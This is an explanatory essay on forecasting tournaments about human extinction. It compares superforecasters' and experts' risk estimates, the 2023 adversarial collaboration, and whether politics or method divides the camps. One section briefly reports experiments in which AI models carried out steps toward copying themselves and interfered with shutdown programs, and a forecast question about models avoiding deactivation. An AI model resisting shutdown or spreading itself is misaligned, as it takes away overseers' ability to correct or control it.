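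The experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys, which Karger finds somewhat reassuring. But the specialists who answer surveys about human extinction may be unusual in the same ways as those who enter tournaments about it.

### Stages and rewards

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussing them. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and everyone could revise one last time. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the tournament.

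All participants had to answer the main questions, which covered extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The organizers had spent about six months defining terms, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the tournament, extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

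The organizers set money aside to pay for accurate answers in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. Nobody can collect such a payment on a question about 2100, so for those questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn money for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. Participants also gave their own forecasts without payment, and the published medians come mainly from these. A participant therefore lost no money by giving an extreme personal forecast for 2100.

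There were prizes for persuasion too. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

### Medians for 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. "Experts" means specialists in the risk being forecast or, for risks from any cause, all the experts together.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
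|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity | 9.05% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
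| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The threshold in the pathogen rows is the death of 1% of humanity, compared with 10% in the other rows. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) reprints the pathogen figures from the institute's full report. The organizers waited until a survey after the tournament to ask about pathogens that kill 10% of humanity, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. At that threshold, the superforecasters' medians were 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Their medians for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively.

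Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought nuclear war was only about a fifth as likely as AI to kill everyone. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests, roughly, that they expected about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction. For AI experts, the figure for AI catastrophes is 25%. Since the two groups gave roughly similar odds that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, most of their disagreement was about whether such a catastrophe would happen.

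The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to only about 0.47%. Medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters presumably had other dangers in mind. Still, even practiced forecasters can only roughly estimate probabilities this small.

Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI in percentage points. In ratio terms, they were almost as far apart on extinction from nuclear war as on extinction from AI, and Clancy estimates that experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. The ratio matters more to someone multiplying a probability by a number of deaths, while the gap in percentage points matters more to a government that wants to keep every catastrophic risk below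 5%.

The choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures can matter a great deal in Clancy's analysis of whether speeding up science does more good than harm if science also makes it easier to build deadly viruses. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should prefer not to speed up science. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth enormously more than that to justify the same preference. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' figures.

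For asteroids and similar dangers, where geology and astronomy provide a record over millions of years, the experts' median forecast was practically the same as the superforecasters'. The experts were more pessimistic about risks with no such record.

### What they expected of AI

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. The median expert forecast an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. The median dates for an AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 among experts and 2050 among superforecasters.

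The groups differed much more on how such systems would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggests that superforecasters saw less danger partly because they expected regulation and slow adoption to spread the effects out.

A survey after the tournament asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or a transformation of the world on that scale.

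| AI forecasts by those who answered the later survey | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 brings the ratio only a little closer to 1. Extending the period by a century brings it much closer, so superforecasters seem to have thought that much of any danger would come later. But only 78 superforecasters and 23 experts answered these questions, and the later survey didn't define "extinction", so the comparison is less exact than it looks in the table.

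### Four months of argument

The teams argued about whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. According to Hadshar's summary, the less worried participants pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them, and that people would defend themselves. The more worried participants listed possible weapons, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and answered that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI, since one side thought this would look too risky and the other thought it would be too efficient to resist.

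These arguments changed few minds. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Because both medians fell, the superforecasters ended slightly further from the experts' original position.

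Even the experts' shift may not have come from persuasion. According to comments under the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts affected the final figures much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. He also says that the news at the time, including increased attention to AI safety, could have reassured some experts.

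Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in the forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and faced no prospect of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which could soon be proved wrong. The same people overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

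That evidence fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Someone who thinks AI will be ordinary until it suddenly becomes dangerous will also make moderate forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. And participants who followed Bayes' rule perfectly could still have failed to converge, for the same reason as Maya and Tom. A superforecaster who finds 6% implausible has some reason to put less trust in the experts who propose it, and a worried expert can put less trust in superforecasters for the same kind of reason.

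Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert wrote that a forecast rested on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that a philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. They kept repeating their arguments because each was asking the other to accept a source before accepting an estimate.

The format also made agreement harder. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow exchanges in written threads among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. These are only a few people's recollections, but the institute took the complaint seriously enough to run a follow-up study in which skeptics and worried forecasters discussed only AI, and at greater length. Their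 views again converged very little.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' accuracy on them and found almost no difference. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the gap between the middle of a class of a hundred and third from the bottom. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was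 better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

The groups were equal on average but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

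| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. By Bayes' rule, each result favors the experts' expectations by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, for example 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. The combined ratio is therefore larger than the 2 to 4 from a single result but smaller than 65, which is still meaningful evidence for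 the experts' view of how fast AI would improve.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

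The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. So the AI results may not show that AI specialists understand their subject better than outsiders. Perhaps specialists generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly. Six results are too few to distinguish these explanations, but a voter who credits the experts for their Olympiad forecast should also count their hydrogen forecast against them.

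The correlations between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of extinction and other long-run risks were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it seems, because each person's score came from a limited set of questions and depended a good deal on luck, and a noisy measure can hide a moderate link. The result does rule out the possibility that the best short-range forecasters shared one clear view of 2100.

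Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. This favors the superforecasters' side if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, but the top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters' better scores also came from predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

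The public's answers are another reason not to judge forecasters by their numbers alone, since people can give a plausible-looking figure for 2100 without any forecasting skill. In an online survey that asked for percentages, members of the public put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fall between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

### Why a record cannot settle the matter

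A long enough record would eventually separate a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 0.38%, and Bayes' rule shows how long it would have to be. Suppose the two give these probabilities to each of many comparable, independent events, and a listener wants to know whose figure is right. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence favors the lower figure by the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to its not happening:

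(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) = 0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.027

A listener who began with no preference would now think the lower figure right with odds of 1.027 to 1, a probability of 50.7%. After *n* non-events the odds are 1.027 multiplied by itself *n* times. To reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, she needs

*n* = ln 20 ÷ ln 1.027 = 2.996 ÷ 0.02665 = 112.4

which means 113 non-events in a row. Humanity will supply one at most, in 2100.

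Each event that happens favors the higher figure by a factor of 7.9 (3 ÷ 0.38), which cancels the evidence from about 78 events that don't. Even if the lower figure is correct and each event has a 0.38% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that at least one of 113 events will happen.

Political priors can make the required record longer still. A listener whose beliefs about technology companies lead her to think the higher figure is ten times as likely to be right needs 199 non-events to reach the same 20 to 1 odds in favor of the lower figure, while a listener with the opposite prior needs only 27. The two could watch the same events for a very long time and still disagree, without either misreading the evidence.

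Dividing the century into shorter periods doesn't provide more evidence. For extinction from AI by 2030, the medians were 0.02% for experts and 0.0001% for superforecasters. Humanity's survival through 2030 would be only 1.0002 times as likely under the superforecasters' median as under the experts'. Voters are right if they say that the disaster doomsayers warn about hasn't happened in any year so far, but the doomsayers among these experts expected nearly all of those years to pass without it.

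Less extreme events are easier to learn from. The median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were 12% and 2.13%. A listener who favored neither forecast would need 29 non-events instead of 113, which is still far too many for events of this size.

Questions about what might lead up to a catastrophe can move opinion much faster. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' view by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by about 1.09 to 1. But either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, and someone could be right about that and quite wrong about whether anybody dies.

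### Forecasts in 2026

Experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on whether and when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

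In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, and they now expect AGI three years earlier than experts do. The two surveys had different panels and definitions, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how far either group's forecasts moved. A better measure is the change among people who answered the institute's question about AI's importance in both 2025 and 2026. The question used a scale on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters raised their average expectation for 2040 by 0.39 of a level, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20.

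The superforecasters have also come to expect faster AI progress than the experts do on a nearer-term question. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of that year left, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an Anthropic model, so both groups may well have underestimated AI again.

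About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

Some people who specialize in forecasting AI expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

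Kokotajlo's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's dates for AGI, but much of the difference could come from the definitions. An AI that can replace software engineers may still be unable to do most other office work. His forecast can be checked soon, unlike a forecast of extinction by 2100. A miss of a year or so would be only weak evidence against it, because his date is a median, which he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

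These revisions affect the old forecasts of extinction, though none is itself a new one. After the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all, implies a 40% chance by 2047. Multiplying that by 1% gives 0.4%, even before counting the years from 2047 to 2070, which is higher than the same superforecasters' overall figure of 0.225% in 2022. This estimate is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and defined AGI differently. But superforecasters who accept the 2026 dates and still hold to their 2022 figure for extinction must have become more confident that people will keep AGI under control.

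## Whether the two camps of forecasters differ in politics or in method

Forecasters who disagree about extinction might be divided by politics, as the public is on climate change, or by how they reason about the future. The most detailed record of such a disagreement is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which describes the follow-up to the 2022 tournament. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out what would resolve their disagreement.

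### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and had them work together in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

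Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

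| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, a response that would have happened without the project.

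Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects were asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new experimental results to learn from. The AI forecasters had less reason to change their views, because nobody could run an experiment on the end of humanity.

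The camps disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave a 1% chance.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the tournament had favored the simplest, that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. To test this, the researchers asked all the participants for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would need many things to go wrong, and that the case for high risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned camp thinks that AI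 is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human goals, and that competition makes companies careless.

A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that *survival* would need many things to go right. The omission matters because each camp thinks the other is predicting an unlikely chain of events.

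Poor communication can't explain much of the 200-fold difference between the two camps' forecasts, because people in each camp could mostly state the other's case. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not.

### How to score a crux

The next explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen in the near future. If so, they should agree more as events unfold. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on a larger question. They and the participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four. Almost all the questions would have answers by 2030.

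For each crux, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. Their forecast if it didn't happen follows by arithmetic. The researchers then calculated two scores. Value of information is how much a person expects to change her forecast when she learns whether the event happened. Value of discrimination is how much closer two people's forecasts are expected to become when they both learn this.

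The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, were the typical pair on this question:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
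| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The score needs a single probability for the crux, so the researchers combined the two estimates by multiplying their odds and taking the square root:

√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%

Weighting the last two gaps by this probability gives the gap that the pair can expect:

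0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than the present gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction, to 21.48 points, or about 5%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%, and seem to have applied the percentage reduction on that scale to the 22.7 points.

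The reduction is small because the gap narrows only if testers find nothing. If testers find the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake barely does, so the gap widens. A consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction, so if Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, their expected gap in percentage points wouldn't have changed. The whole one-point reduction comes from their different estimates of that likelihood.

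The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect evidence to change their forecasts. Someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise her forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Every crux can therefore score low even if some evidence would change skeptics' minds. The median skeptic said that a positive finding by METR would raise her forecast tenfold, to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

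These scores also cover only one question at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might move people much more than a single one would, and nobody knows how well people predict their own changes of mind. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* objects that the cruxes don't help a reader improve her understanding of how the world works. That seems fair, because a score can rank a question without explaining why it matters.

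### Later evidence on dangerous capabilities

Since 2023, testers have reported parts of what the best crux describes. In controlled experiments published in 2025, AI models completed many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, and some models interfered with programs meant to shut them down. Models have become much more capable since then. But the question requires all three abilities together, and the models must be able to avoid deactivation "in the wild", not only in a test.

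Partial results like these may not reduce the disagreement between the camps. One skeptic expected that models might have the abilities "in a very weak" form, and thought finding them would lead people to strengthen their defenses. Some of the concerned participants said a positive finding would make them *less* worried, because it would mean testers were catching dangerous behavior in time.

### Agreement over a thousand years

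The third explanation was that the camps disagree about the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
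|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The two camps nearly agreed on the risk of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years, and disagreed mainly about when it would come. The concerned group expected it this century if it came at all, while the skeptics expected most of it later. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics explained the delay by pointing to slow progress in robotics, tasks that would still need people, and the chance that society would decide not to use such systems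 widely.

The 30% and 40% figures overstate how closely the two camps agree. The agreement depends on including outcomes much milder than extinction. The skeptics' median for the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other camp's was 12%, a 600-fold difference. The skeptics' medians for the three periods also add up to about 40% instead of 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but the gap suggests that small changes in the question could move the total by several points.

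The skeptics were not clearly the more optimistic group, though. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. Karger said in the interview that the concerned participants were also more confident that life would be very good if humanity survived.

### Base rates and long arguments

The last explanation was that the camps disagree about AI because their broader worldviews differ. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups used base rates, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, but drew them from very different sets of cases.

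The camps also treated theory differently. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. The median concerned participant would have cut her forecast from 25% to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue human goals that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median skeptic wouldn't have changed her forecast.

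This fits the idea that the camps differ in method, but it doesn't establish that either has a general method. Another commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants may trust long arguments only about AI, in which case they could be making an exception for an idea they like. A third commenter suggested that the difference comes from the subject. Someone who predicts a break with all of history needs a long argument to explain why, while a skeptic can point to the past. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to see how the same people forecast on other subjects.

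Some evidence suggests that the camps differ in their general outlook on risk, not only in their views on AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one catastrophic risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Karger wonders whether the camps would also disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cold War, a question unrelated to AI. But he notes that the link between the estimates could have a simpler cause, since someone who expects powerful AI might expect it to make pandemics and wars more dangerous too.

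Commenters also argued about how much the skeptics' resistance counts against the long arguments. One superforecaster thought that if careful people with good records spend many hours on an argument and remain unconvinced, its supporters should trust it less. A concerned participant replied that the organizers had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed. That objection holds for the 2023 project but is weaker for the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters with a wider range of views also barely changed their minds.

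### What is known about forecasters' politics

A political explanation requires that the two camps differ in politics, and there is little evidence that they do. The best evidence concerns effective altruism, the movement many of the concerned participants came from. In the movement's 2019 survey, 72% of respondents placed themselves on the left or center left and about 3% on the right or center right. The respondents were self-selected, and not all of them were worried about AI.

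The Good Judgment Project's published profiles of superforecasters deal mostly with intelligence, open-mindedness and effort, and don't include the comparison of left and right needed to test whether the camps differ in politics. American academics and technology workers tend to favor Democrats, but AI researchers are only a small part of either group, and many of them aren't American. If superforecasters turned out to lean left, as effective altruists do, party couldn't explain why the two groups disagree.

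Asking the 22 participants how they vote wouldn't have settled whether the two camps differ in politics. If all 11 concerned participants leaned left and only seven of the 11 skeptics did, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. A proper test would need hundreds of forecasters. It could borrow from *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), which describes two studies of 6,181 people in the United States that tested whether political ideology predicts how well people update their beliefs on evidence.

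The timing counts against a partisan explanation. The camps were already far apart in 2022. When the collaboration began in April 2023, YouGov's polls still showed liberals and conservatives about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, so the public had hardly any political divide for forecasters to copy.

The content of the arguments also suggests that the two camps disagree mainly about facts and causes rather than politics. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under that scheme, almost everything on the 2023 participants' lists is factual or causal, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone or whether companies will be careful. None of the main arguments depends on whether extinction would be bad or how large a government should be. Politics can still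 influence factual beliefs, and a person's views on regulation could affect how well she expects society to respond to danger.

Skeptics on climate change usually oppose strict climate policies, but the AI skeptics didn't treat their low forecasts as a reason to do nothing. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

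The participants also forecast whether AI would become a party issue, meaning that by 2030 the share of Americans who call AI a top priority would be at least twice as large in one party as in the other. The median forecast in both camps was a 20% chance. By the researchers' measure, knowing the answer would not help the typical member of either camp judge the risk of catastrophe. This doesn't show how the forecasters vote, but they evidently didn't see the parties' positions as informative about that risk.

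### Deferring to one's own side

The evidence of group influence is stronger than the evidence of partisanship. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community recommended most of the concerned participants, so these participants may have learned about AI risk from the same writers and might have suffered socially or professionally for changing their minds. Nine of the skeptics came from the small community of superforecasters. Neither camp's members reached their views independently, so agreement within each camp is weak evidence that the camp is right.

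For each camp, the most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

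Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that peers might matter so much because people want to fit in, or because people reason that something important must have happened if colleagues they trust have changed their minds. They think the second explanation is more likely, and the skeptics' answers support this. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%, while someone who mainly wanted to agree with the group would go further.

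The skeptics' indifference to the safety researchers is also less tribal than it seems. If a researcher's estimate falls from 20% to 10%, a skeptic at 0.1% still thinks it is a hundred times too high, so she learns little from the change. The fair comparison would be to ask skeptics what they would think if the safety researchers became *more* worried. The concerned group was asked a similar question, about a rise among superforecasters, which would have been a move toward the concerned group's own view. The median concerned participant said the rise would leave her at 28%, compared with about 17% if it didn't happen.

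### Foxes, hedgehogs and ideology

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is the best-known evidence on whether ideology or method matters more to accuracy. He asked the specialists in his study about their politics and how they think, and compared the answers with their forecasting records. Their style of thinking made more difference to their accuracy than whether they were on the left or the right, or generally optimistic or pessimistic about the world, both of which mattered little. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for the two styles. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and readily admit doubt. Foxes were better forecasters, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields.

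The side people take in one argument isn't enough to classify the skeptics as foxes and the concerned group as hedgehogs. Tetlock used a questionnaire to make that distinction. Several concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, and the skeptics' view that "the world usually changes slowly" is a big idea, as is the concerned group's view of superintelligence.

Even the foxes in Tetlock's study did worse than good statistical models. They also tended to be politically moderate, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage came from their style of thinking and how much from their moderation. Ideology could still have influenced the forecasts even though the left and right were equally accurate, since liberals and conservatives could have made equally large mistakes in opposite directions.

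The time span is the greatest obstacle. Rosenberg and colleagues cite later work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. This is encouraging, but the questions concerned slow changes in world politics, where the past is a reasonable guide. The two camps disagree about whether the past is also a guide to advanced AI.

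### Tribal without a party

A group becomes tribal when its members choose forecasts by who holds them rather than by how accurate the forecaster has been. Rival schools of economists or doctors can do this even when they vote the same way. Both AI camps have some of the conditions for it. They recruit from small networks, rely on different authorities and rarely face a result that proves them wrong.

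Most participants in each camp said they would change their forecasts depending on whether METR found dangerous abilities. METR belongs to neither political party, and its findings could count against either camp. Participants said this in 2023, when they did not yet have to change anything, so it is unclear whether they will revise their forecasts when the results arrive. For now, a voter who wants to know why a forecaster says 20% or 0.1% will probably learn more by asking whose judgment the forecaster trusts and what past cases the forecast starts from than by asking how the forecaster votes.

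## Methods for judging forecasters by accuracy instead of allegiance

If voters could see how often forecasters are right, they wouldn't need to know how those forecasters vote or whom they admire. Researchers have tried to make accuracy count for more than loyalty by changing what forecasters are rewarded for, how the public hears forecasts, or how people answer questions about them.

### Scored tournaments

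In political arguments, each side can cite only the predictions it got right. Forecasting tournaments prevent this by having everyone answer the same questions, which the organizers choose. The organizers then score the answers with a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Tetlock and colleagues call such tournaments potential "epistemic game changers" because they let people compare the records of those with opposing views far more precisely than usual.

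Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build up track records long enough to do this. People who were accurate in the past are the most likely to be accurate again, but the evidence for this comes from short-range questions.

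Organizers can also undermine a proper scoring rule by awarding money only to the forecaster with the best score. Suppose 100 equally informed people all think an event has a 70% chance. If they all report 70%, they tie, but if one of them reports 100% instead, she wins outright seven times in ten. Paying all forecasters according to their own scores removes this incentive to exaggerate.

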